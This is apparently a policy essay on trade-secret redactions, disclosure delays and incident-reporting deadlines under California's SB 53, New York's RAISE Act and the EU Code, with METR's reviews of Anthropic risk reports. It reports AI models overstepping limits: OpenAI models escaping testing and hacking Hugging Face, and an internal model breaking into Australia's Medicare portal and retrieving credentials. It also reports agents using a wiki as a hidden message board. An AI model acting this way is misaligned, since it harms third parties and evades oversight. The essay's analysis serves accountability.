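On the evidence so far, California has the better case, because xAI has not pointed to a secret that a summary would reveal. The law's weakness is that it gives developers no way to claim a real secret. A developer that had found a valuable archive would have to name it or risk violating the law with a vaguer description. California could adopt something like Margoni and King's proposal for the EU, and let the developer omit the name if it justified the omission and gave the name to a regulator in confidence.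 Hattingh concedes that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's need.

### What a ruling would mean for laws about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. xAI isn't challenging either law in this case. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on free speech could endanger both, along with a similar law in Illinois. A ruling for xAI on takings or vagueness would threaten them less. Hattingh says SB 53 and RAISE are safer from a takings claim because they exempt trade secrets and aim to prevent mass deaths and billion-dollar damage.

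The catastrophic-risk laws may be more vulnerable than AB 2013 to a free-speech challenge. The source of a dataset is a fact, but an estimate of how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon is partly a judgement. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products pose to children, because it required them to give opinions about harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements. By that reasoning, a law requiring developers to publish the tests they ran and the results would be easier to defend than one requiring their opinion of the overall danger.

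They also advise tying disclosures to products, which is harder when the people at risk are not customers. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI systems. A hospital that an AI agent might attack isn't making that choice, and the developer may not be selling the model at all. If the lenient tests cover only information for potential customers, states will find it hardest to require disclosure for anyone else. A state could argue that customers also want to know about catastrophic risks, but that argument is weak for a model that only its developer uses.

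Even if California won in the Ninth Circuit, Bernal would still have to rule on the constitutional claims with fuller evidence, because the appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief. Federal courts in New York and Illinois don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit. If California lost, laws that require companies to report to a regulator might still survive, since Bernal distinguished these from laws that make companies address the public. Whatever the Ninth Circuit decides, the Supreme Court could change the rules on compelled speech that Bernal applied if it agrees to hear the drug industry's challenge to Oregon's price law.

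## 2025 and 2026: trade-secret redactions in frontier AI safety documents

SB 53, California's catastrophic-risk law from September 2025, lets AI developers redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets from their safety documents. The state gives them no such exemption for training data. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same wording as SB 53. Neither law requires developers to show officials what they have redacted.

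### What developers must publish

Both laws apply to frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk across all their frontier models. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must follow its own framework, review it every year, and publish and explain any important change within 30 days.

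A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from that model, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. An AI agent that could shut down the computers of a hundred hospitals would probably qualify, though one that shut down a single hospital's computers for an afternoon might not.

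New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The act requires the same frameworks and reports as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, although New York's framework must describe each topic "in detail".

### What counts as a necessary redaction?

SB 53 lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In principle, "necessary" is a demanding standard. A developer may not remove a whole page if removing one number would protect the secret, and it may not redact a number as a trade secret if rivals already know it.

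But the developer decides what is necessary, and neither law defines a trade secret. Hattingh points out that procedures, methods and techniques can qualify, and a safety framework consists largely of these. The standard also requires only that a redaction be necessary to protect the secret, regardless of how much the public needs the information. A redaction could meet that standard by protecting a fairly minor secret and still remove the most important safety fact in the document.

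The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, but only as far as the reason for the redaction permits. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither law expressly entitles officials to read that text, though an attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions required by federal law. It would also have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for other people to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. The Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) dropped both provisions. A developer can now discard the unredacted text after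 five years even if people still use the model.

The rules for hiding a chemical's name are stricter in almost every respect.

| | US chemical laws | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company file evidence for its claim? | Usually, and EPCRA requires a new filing every year | No, it only describes the redaction |
| Does a regulator hold the withheld information? | Yes | No |
| Can the public challenge the claim? | Yes, by petition under EPCRA | The laws provide no procedure |
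| Is there an exception for danger? | TSCA has one for unreasonable risks, and both laws let doctors obtain names | No |
| Does the secrecy end? | Most TSCA claims expire after ten years unless renewed | The laws set no date |

The security staff of a hospital that an AI model might attack may need details that would be dangerous to publish. Because there is no equivalent to the doctors' exception, they have no right to get those details, even if they promise confidentiality.

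The laws have some safeguards against abuse. Developers may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless it is reasonable and made in good faith. An unnecessary redaction would probably also make the document non-compliant. California's attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million, and New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

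California also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it bars developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. Such an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a redacted passage contains no trade secret. New York's law has no such protection.

A developer may not need to redact anything, however, because the transparency report has to contain only summaries of risk assessments. A summary can leave out an awkward result without marking the gap, and people outside the company cannot compare it with an assessment they have never seen. A missing document is easier to notice. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published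 risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. The group could make this accusation because the commitment was public.

### What only officials receive

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York, developers will send them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any different schedule.

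Both states exempt these summaries and developers' reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests. California's legislature justified this on safety rather than commercial grounds, finding that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

That is a good reason to withhold a description of an unfixed weakness, but not every page. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, an agency normally has to release the harmless parts of a record if it can separate them from the rest. California's exemption covers the entire report, even if most of it would inform the public without helping an attacker.

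The public will get some information indirectly, through state reports. From January 2027, California's emergency office must report yearly to the legislature and governor on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The law doesn't require these reports to cover internal-use summaries. New York's yearly reports start in 2028 and may include anything the state's AI office considers relevant to frontier model safety, as long as it doesn't compromise trade secrets or security.

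New York's office can also pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California expressly allows officials to share incident reports and employees' reports, but it doesn't mention sharing the internal-use summaries, and it limits access to them to staff with a specific need to know. If a developer concluded that an internal model could attack hospitals, California's emergency office might learn of it within three months, but the state's health officials might not.

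### The European rules

European regulators see more than American ones, but developers may redact more from what they publish. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a safety report on each of their most advanced models. Developers may redact these documents only where national security law requires it.

Under the Code, developers should publish summarised versions only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards, as well as sensitive commercial information. Sensitive commercial information is a wider category than trade secrets and could include a launch date or contract terms.

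Once the AI Office has the full documents, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information in them. They may request only what is strictly necessary for their work. The exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive still apply, but Article 78 doesn't give the public a way to ask for a particular passage.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for not distinguishing between disclosure to the public and confidential disclosure to regulators. The distinction matters because a worry about copying is a poor reason to keep anything from the AI Office. The Code largely respects this distinction.

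The AI Office still depends on developers to decide what goes into the documents. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Code names the stages at which developers must disclose information but mostly lets them decide what is relevant. In one of its examples, OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model was able to do, and the model sometimes refused a dangerous request. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the task.

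That is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. A developer that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for the same model. Outsiders can't understand the score without knowing which rule the developer used, and disclosing the rule would give a rival almost no advantage.

### What Anthropic removed from its risk reports

The best evidence on redactions comes from Anthropic, which has let METR compare the public and unredacted versions of some of its risk reports. METR considers what kind of information Anthropic removed, whether the stated reason is accurate, whether the redaction fairly weighs the public's interest, and whether the missing text affects any of METR's disagreements with the report.

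In its 2025 report on its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic left out technical details of how it filtered data and trained its models, how successive models differed, and how its internal research was going. Anthropic said these details could help people misuse AI or were commercially sensitive. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted these reasons and found the redactions reasonable.

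METR asked Anthropic to summarise one redacted part, on how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of how much more effective computing power it had used to train the newer model, but it kept the estimate secret. METR thought this was appropriate, but the estimate had influenced its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR on that point.

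In March 2026 METR reviewed five redactions in Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without helping the public understand the risk much better, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

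METR also noticed that one of the four "intellectual property" passages contained only commercially sensitive information, not intellectual property. This was harmless in a voluntary report, but SB 53 doesn't allow companies to redact all commercially sensitive information. If Anthropic had removed the passage from a legally required document, it would have needed another justification.

In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had redacted commercial information only where publication would reveal more than the public benefit justified. Under this policy, Anthropic weighs the secret against the value of disclosure, which SB 53 doesn't require. But Anthropic makes that judgment itself, and readers can't always tell what information it weighed. The contents list of its February 2026 risk report shows one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", with no title.

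### Problems that involved no redaction

Some of the most serious problems METR found did not involve redactions. The Opus 4.6 risk report said that none of 16 surveyed employees believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had initially answered that it could, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. Anthropic had disclosed this in a separate document, but the risk report gave only the unanimous result.

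METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions in private. It learned from the answers that an automated check for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had done a basic human review of those tasks, which reassured METR. The public learned of the failure because METR included it in its own review.

METR also examined the part of the February report on the risk of AI automating research. It judged that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, a problem it would have missed by checking only the redactions. For instance, the report had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

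Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, shows that developers sometimes publish facts they would rather withhold. The company disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been switched off for eleven months on platforms used by contractors, who had 133 million exchanges with its models. It also admitted that its February report had overlooked this risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

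But Anthropic redacted one incident from the same report entirely. It had asked an instance of its own model, Claude, to review a draft using internal documents and messages, and it published the model's criticism of this redaction. According to the model's review, the incident was among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and the company could have published a more abstract version.

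The reviewer was Anthropic's own product, so it was hardly independent, and its review took only 24 minutes. Still, the suggestion of an abstract version is sensible, because a reader could learn what kind of thing a model did, how serious it was and how the company caught it without learning the details Anthropic wanted to protect. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can order an outside audit of the report, had not asked for one when the report came out.

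Outside reviewers also depend on the company's permission. In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on dangerous model behaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact only sensitive details.

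OpenAI has had a similar arrangement. METR's Lucas Sato said the public version of METR's GPT-5 evaluation left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. None of these omissions affected METR's conclusions.

METR's findings suggest that redactions have so far hidden little that would change an outsider's view of the risk. But the developers gave METR access voluntarily. A company that planned to use a trade-secret claim to hide a damaging result would have little reason to give such access, and SB 53 wouldn't require it to.

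### One hidden test result under two procedures

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 40 simulated hospital networks. The model takes control of 4 of them with ordinary tools and 26 with a search method that the developer invented. The developer plans to release the model and wants to hide the second result, because rivals would infer from such a large jump that it has found a powerful method.

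Under SB 53, the developer itself decides whether a redaction is necessary. In its transparency report, the developer states that the model took control of four networks with ordinary tools, then notes that it has redacted "results of further capability tests" as a trade secret. The developer keeps the full text for five years and files nothing with the state.

The hospitals can write to the developer, since the report must include a way to contact it, but the developer needn't tell them anything. The attorney general could sue, but would first need a reason to suspect that the redaction was improper. The state's best argument might be that publishing the lower figure without the higher one was misleading. The developer would reply that it had marked the redaction. It could also avoid the argument by omitting both figures and writing only that the model had "significant cyber capabilities".

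A procedure modelled on the chemical right-to-know law, EPCRA, would work differently:

1. The developer files the full report with a regulator, together with a signed substantiation, which must cover, among other things, whether a rival could discover the result by testing the released model.
2. The public version gives a substitute for the missing result, as a chemical's generic class replaces its name. It might say that the model took control of more than half the networks in the developer's strongest test.
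3. A hospital petitions for the exact result, and the developer has to send evidence if the regulator finds its reasons sufficient.
4. The regulator rules on the claim, and the loser can go to court.

The developer would probably lose its claim to the number but keep the method secret. A rival could learn from the figure 26 that a better method exists, but not how it works. If the developer could show that even knowing this would be valuable to a rival, the hospitals would still have the substitute from the second step, which is enough for them to see that the danger is serious.

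But EPCRA's timetable is too slow for AI. EPA can take nine months to decide a petition, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The procedure also has no general exception for danger, so a valid trade secret would stay secret no matter how much the hospitals needed it.

### A public-interest exception

Hattingh proposes such an exception for AI. A developer could not redact a trade secret if disclosing it was necessary to "reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact the information if publishing it would endanger public safety or national security. The law could also list certain secrets, such as a model's weights, that developers would never have to disclose.

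Developers would send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. Before any ruling, the developer could propose another way to inform the public, such as replacing an exact figure with a range. Legislators could decide whether the attorney general had to review every redaction, or they could give the job to an independent body.

Other laws already limit trade secrecy in this way. Hattingh cites a California law that excludes certain health and safety data from trade-secret protection, and Pennsylvania's rules on storage tanks, which can require disclosure of a trade secret that concerns public health or the environment.

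In the hospital example, the exception would probably require the developer to publish the result of 26 out of 40, or something close to it, but might not require the method. Hattingh gives the harder case of a new testing procedure that rivals could copy as soon as they knew its basic idea. Outsiders can't judge the test without knowing that idea, but publishing it would give away the secret. His exception would favour publication if the public could not otherwise understand the risk, which seems right for a test used to decide whether a dangerous model is safe to release.

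Developers have some good reasons to want more deference. They usually know better than a state lawyer which details would help an attacker or a rival, and every extra copy of an unredacted report could be stolen. METR's reviews suggest that at least one developer has used redactions sparingly. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, while giving government the power to verify their claims.

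These are good reasons to let developers make the first decision, but not to leave it unchecked. For redactions, SB 53 relies on trust in developers, with little verification. Some developers may now accept stricter rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's own models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

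Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, share Hattingh's aim but oppose public-interest exceptions to trade secret law. They expect such exceptions to be uncertain and too broad, and to work badly. They would instead involve third parties in deciding what the public needs to know, and create stewards to act in the public's interest.

Their concern about uncertainty applies to Hattingh's wording. A developer might not know before publication what a court would think "reasonably" informs the public, and a cautious one could respond by writing less to begin with. Outside reviewers can deal with this better than a rule about redactions can, because they can ask about what the developer left out. METR found the failed automated check this way.

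But a reviewer who finds that a redaction hides a serious danger can't help the hospitals if the developer can veto the review. The two proposals therefore work better together. Independent reviewers would read the full documents and identify what the public needs to know, and an exception like Hattingh's would let the state require its publication.

New York may be able to require some additional disclosure without a new law. Its AI office can make rules that add reporting or publication requirements, including a requirement that developers send the office their frameworks. It could perhaps also collect their reasons for redactions, but it probably couldn't forbid a redaction that the RAISE Act allows.

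Federal law could replace some of these state rules. One proposed federal liability law, described by Hattingh, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they published certain information. They could redact trade secrets only if these were "unrelated to the safety" of the product, so a developer that wanted the protection could not hide the hospital result. Because participation would be voluntary, the law would also be easier to defend against a takings claim. By contrast, a draft bill by Anthropic that Politico published in October 2026 would override some state AI laws, although Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a weaker federal rule on trade secrets could leave Californians with less information than they get now.

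## 2019 to 2026: delaying AI safety findings instead of withholding them

A developer that redacts a trade secret under SB 53 never has to publish it, even after every rival has found out the same thing. As a compromise, a law could let the developer delay publication. It would keep its lead for a while but still have to tell outsiders eventually. Most secrets lose commercial value as competitors catch up, while people exposed to an undisclosed hazard stay exposed. The case for secrecy therefore usually weakens over time as the harm adds up.

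### Four forms of delay

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period | Results of US trials of unapproved drugs, normally due within three years | The date may be too late for a serious hazard |
| Release on an event | Details of a software flaw, published after the maker fixes it | The event may never happen |
| Expiry unless renewed | Secret chemical names under the ten-year limit in US law | Renewal can become routine |
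| Immediate notice to officials, publication later | A chemical leak, which the company reports at once and describes in a public notice afterwards | Officials may not act, and publication may never follow |

A law can combine these, for instance by requiring publication after a fix or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

How long a company should delay a finding, and whom it can tell early, depend on why it wants to wait. If the concern is competition, the delay should end once rivals could learn the information in other ways. The company can tell a hospital's security staff straight away, because a hospital doesn't build AI models. If the concern is security, the delay should end once people have had time to protect themselves. The company may need to tell its rivals first, because their models may have the same weakness.

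### Software flaws and the 90-day deadline

Security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public, but the maker may never fix it. Giving the maker 90 days before going public has become a common compromise, largely because of Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in its own and other companies' products.

Google Project Zero (2019) tells each software maker that it will publish the details of a security flaw after 90 days. If the maker releases a fix before then, the team publishes 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it.

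For example, Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, includes a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. If Apple releases a fix by the deadline, the details come out 30 days after the fix, so a fix on 10 December leads to publication on 9 January, and one on 20 January leads to publication on 19 February. If there is no fix, the details come out on 28 January. Apple gains nothing by stalling, and it can't extend the deadline by itself because Google's researchers also have the information.

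The team added the list in July 2025 and now announces each report within about a week of making it. According to The Record, the announcement gives the maker, the product and the dates, but no technical details that would help someone find the flaw. Willis (2025), writing for the team, explains that a chip maker may fix its own software long before the companies that use the chip pass the fix on to users, who are safe only once they have installed it. An early notice lets those companies ask the chip maker what is coming. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change. An attacker learns which product to examine, although a name like "macOS Frameworks" still leaves a great deal of code to search.

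An AI developer could do the same with a safety finding. It could announce that a model's safeguards had failed in a certain kind of test and promise the details by 1 March. Outsiders would then know that details were missing and would notice if they didn't appear on time. But the developer usually has the only copy of its findings, so nobody else can publish them if it misses the deadline. That is a good reason to put the deadline into law.

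### GPT-2 and Google DeepMind's embargo

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was a security delay. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest version of the model in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. It looked for signs of misuse in the meantime and reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of any. That finding doesn't show whether the delay prevented misuse or the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI also didn't fully control the timing, because in August two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

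However, OpenAI delayed only the model. In February, anyone could read what GPT-2 could do and why OpenAI was worried about it. When the hazard lies in the model itself, developers can usually publish the findings first.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months for competitive reasons. One employee told the newspaper that the laboratory had blocked a paper showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. A person close to DeepMind replied that it didn't block papers about security vulnerabilities, and published them after giving the affected companies time to fix the flaws. All of these accounts were anonymous.

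A six-month delay in publishing seems reasonable for a cheaper way to train a model, which rivals could copy at once and few other people need. The same delay is much harder to defend for evidence that a model is unsafe, since people are using the model in the meantime. Losing customers because of that evidence wouldn't count as a competitive loss.

### How long should a competitive delay last?

Suppose a developer finds that a new training method makes its models more useful but also more likely to ignore instructions. Publishing the warning would reveal the method to rivals. In this example, with invented figures, the secret is initially worth $10 million a month to the developer, and its value halves every six months as rivals catch up. Secrecy also causes an expected $2.5 million of harm a month to outsiders, who would take precautions if they knew about the problem.

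After six months the secret is worth $5 million a month, and after twelve months it is worth $2.5 million, the same as the harm. Up to then each extra month of secrecy is worth more to the developer than it costs outsiders. After that it is worth less. The break-even time is

t = ln(V/H)/λ

V is the starting monthly value, H is the monthly expected harm, ln is the natural logarithm, and λ is the rate at which the value decays. The value after t months is V multiplied by e to the power −λt, and setting this equal to H gives the formula. If the value halves every six months, λ is ln(2)/6, or about 0.116 a month. When V is four times H, t = ln(4)/0.116, or 12 months.

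If H is at least as large as V, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the developer should publish immediately. Even the first month of secrecy then harms outsiders at least as much as it benefits the developer, and later months are worse because the value of secrecy keeps falling.

V should include only the developer's advantage over rivals, not the benefit of avoiding lawsuits. H should include only harm that publication would prevent. If publication would also help criminals, the developer needs a separate security delay, which this formula doesn't cover.

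Over the whole year, the developer gains about $65 million from secrecy and outsiders lose $30 million. The total is favourable, but the main objection is that the outsiders didn't agree to their loss and receive none of the gain. The developer can't buy their consent without first telling them about the risk. The formula is therefore best used as an upper limit on secrecy about slight risks. If the $2.5 million stands for a small chance that many people die, the developer should publish at once, whatever the secret is worth.

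After a year's delay, the developer may also have replaced the model, so the warning would reach people who had stopped using it. The secret's commercial value probably falls faster in AI too, given how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. If that value halved every two months, the same figures would give a delay of four months. A company might replace a model it uses only internally even sooner. The deadline for disclosing AI safety findings should therefore be the end of a fixed period or just before the developer starts using a successor trained with the same method, whichever is earlier.

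Another problem is that the developer supplies all three numbers. Claiming that the secret is worth $20 million a month instead of $10 million extends the delay by only one halving period, or six months. Exaggerating how long the value lasts has a larger effect. If the developer claims that the value halves every twelve months instead of every six, the delay doubles to two years, and with both exaggerations it becomes three. Outsiders can't check the estimate of harm at all while the finding is secret.

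*Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that decisions about the course of AI development need evidence that outsiders can examine. It would be safer for legislators to set one short default delay for all developers, and require any developer that wants longer to prove its figures to a regulator.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

When a model has already done something dangerous, laws set much shorter deadlines, but only for telling officials. The statute on CounselStack gives California's deadlines, and the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives New York's. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes the deadlines in the EU's voluntary code.

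| Rules | Normal deadline | When the clock starts | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for some other serious harms | The developer becomes aware | |

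New York's deadline is harder to avoid, because a developer can't postpone the report by taking longer to reach a firm conclusion. But neither state sets a date for publishing individual incidents, so the public has to rely on the states' anonymised yearly reports. If a model attacks an organisation, the organisation might only find out from the developer, but neither state's deadline requires the developer to tell it.

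OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website in 2026 shows what can happen without such a duty. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, so it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the timeline, based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

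| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw exists | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes the breach public | 97 |

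OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing billions of old training and test runs after its models had hacked Hugging Face. Better monitoring might have shortened the first 54 days, but a reporting deadline would not have, because it is counted from when the developer finds out. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. Counted from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August.

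Neither kind of delay explains those 29 days well. OpenAI's competitors would have learned nothing from a private email to Services Australia. The email would have improved security, since the portal had a flaw that someone else could have found and used. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the response as well as the breach.

OpenAI sent the notice to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office didn't hear for nine days, partly because of the government's own delays. Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026) reports that Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was also unacceptable. A rule that sets a deadline therefore also needs to specify who must receive the report.

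The early notice may also have been wrong. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that OpenAI later listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Companies could cite this as a reason to wait until they are sure, but an agency that hears early can investigate for itself, and New York lets developers amend a report when they learn more.

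Even so, the state deadlines would probably not have applied. New York counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the government said the model had accessed no personal information. Weeks earlier, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws didn't cover another recent case, in which OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. Johnston wants legislators to expand the laws because voluntary disclosure has limits.

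On 16 September, eight days before the Medicare breach became public, OpenAI announced a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases of misbehaving models. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties will take longer, with no stated limit. Security and legal duties can also delay the details. Employees who think their managers are wrong to keep a case quiet can appeal to senior leaders.

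To its credit, OpenAI doesn't appear to list competition among the reasons for delay. It has also committed to deadlines that no American law requires. But the slowest cases are the ones with outside victims, who would benefit most from a quick warning. OpenAI could reduce this problem by always giving those victims an initial notice, which the scheme allows but doesn't guarantee. One of the first six cases it published under the scheme was from October 2025, eleven months before publication.

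Outsiders also can't tell how many cases are still awaiting disclosure. The office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, complained in a letter that OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote earlier activities in May and June 2026 but declined to describe or count them. A public list like Project Zero's, with a date for each case and no details, would answer that complaint without helping an attacker.

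### The cryptography findings

The strongest recent case for a long security delay concerns the encryption that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of this encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and worked with it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

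The public knows to switch to newer "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and uses different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. The government has urged everyone to switch sooner, and a hospital can start without knowing how the attacks work. A full description of the attacks would help the hospital slightly, but it would be far more useful to a criminal.

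Anthropic had handled similar research differently in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail. One weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so delaying publication would have protected nobody. The contrast suggests that Anthropic based its December decision on the danger, not on a general preference for secrecy.

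Secrecy still had drawbacks. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies didn't name an affected algorithm, so the public couldn't tell, for example, whether the weaknesses extended to the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

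Ninety days would probably be too short, because replacing encryption means changing systems all over the world, whereas one company can fix a flaw in its own program. Ninety days from Anthropic and OpenAI's statement is 5 March. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, after bringing the work forward by several years, and many hospitals will surely take longer.

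But the delay shouldn't be indefinite. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, keeping these findings secret will protect people only for a while, and owners who put off the switch because nobody has shown them an attack may be unprepared when an adversary finds one. The companies' statement gives no date or event that would end the secrecy. The companies could promise to publish once independent experts agree that the most important systems have switched, and have those experts review the decision every six months until then.

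Publishing the dates of discovery might hint to competitors or foreign governments how fast the companies' models are improving, but it would hardly help anyone break a code. Without the dates, the public can't check whether the companies told the government as promptly as they say. The companies could at least show the dates to an outside reviewer now and let the reviewer say publicly how long the companies waited.
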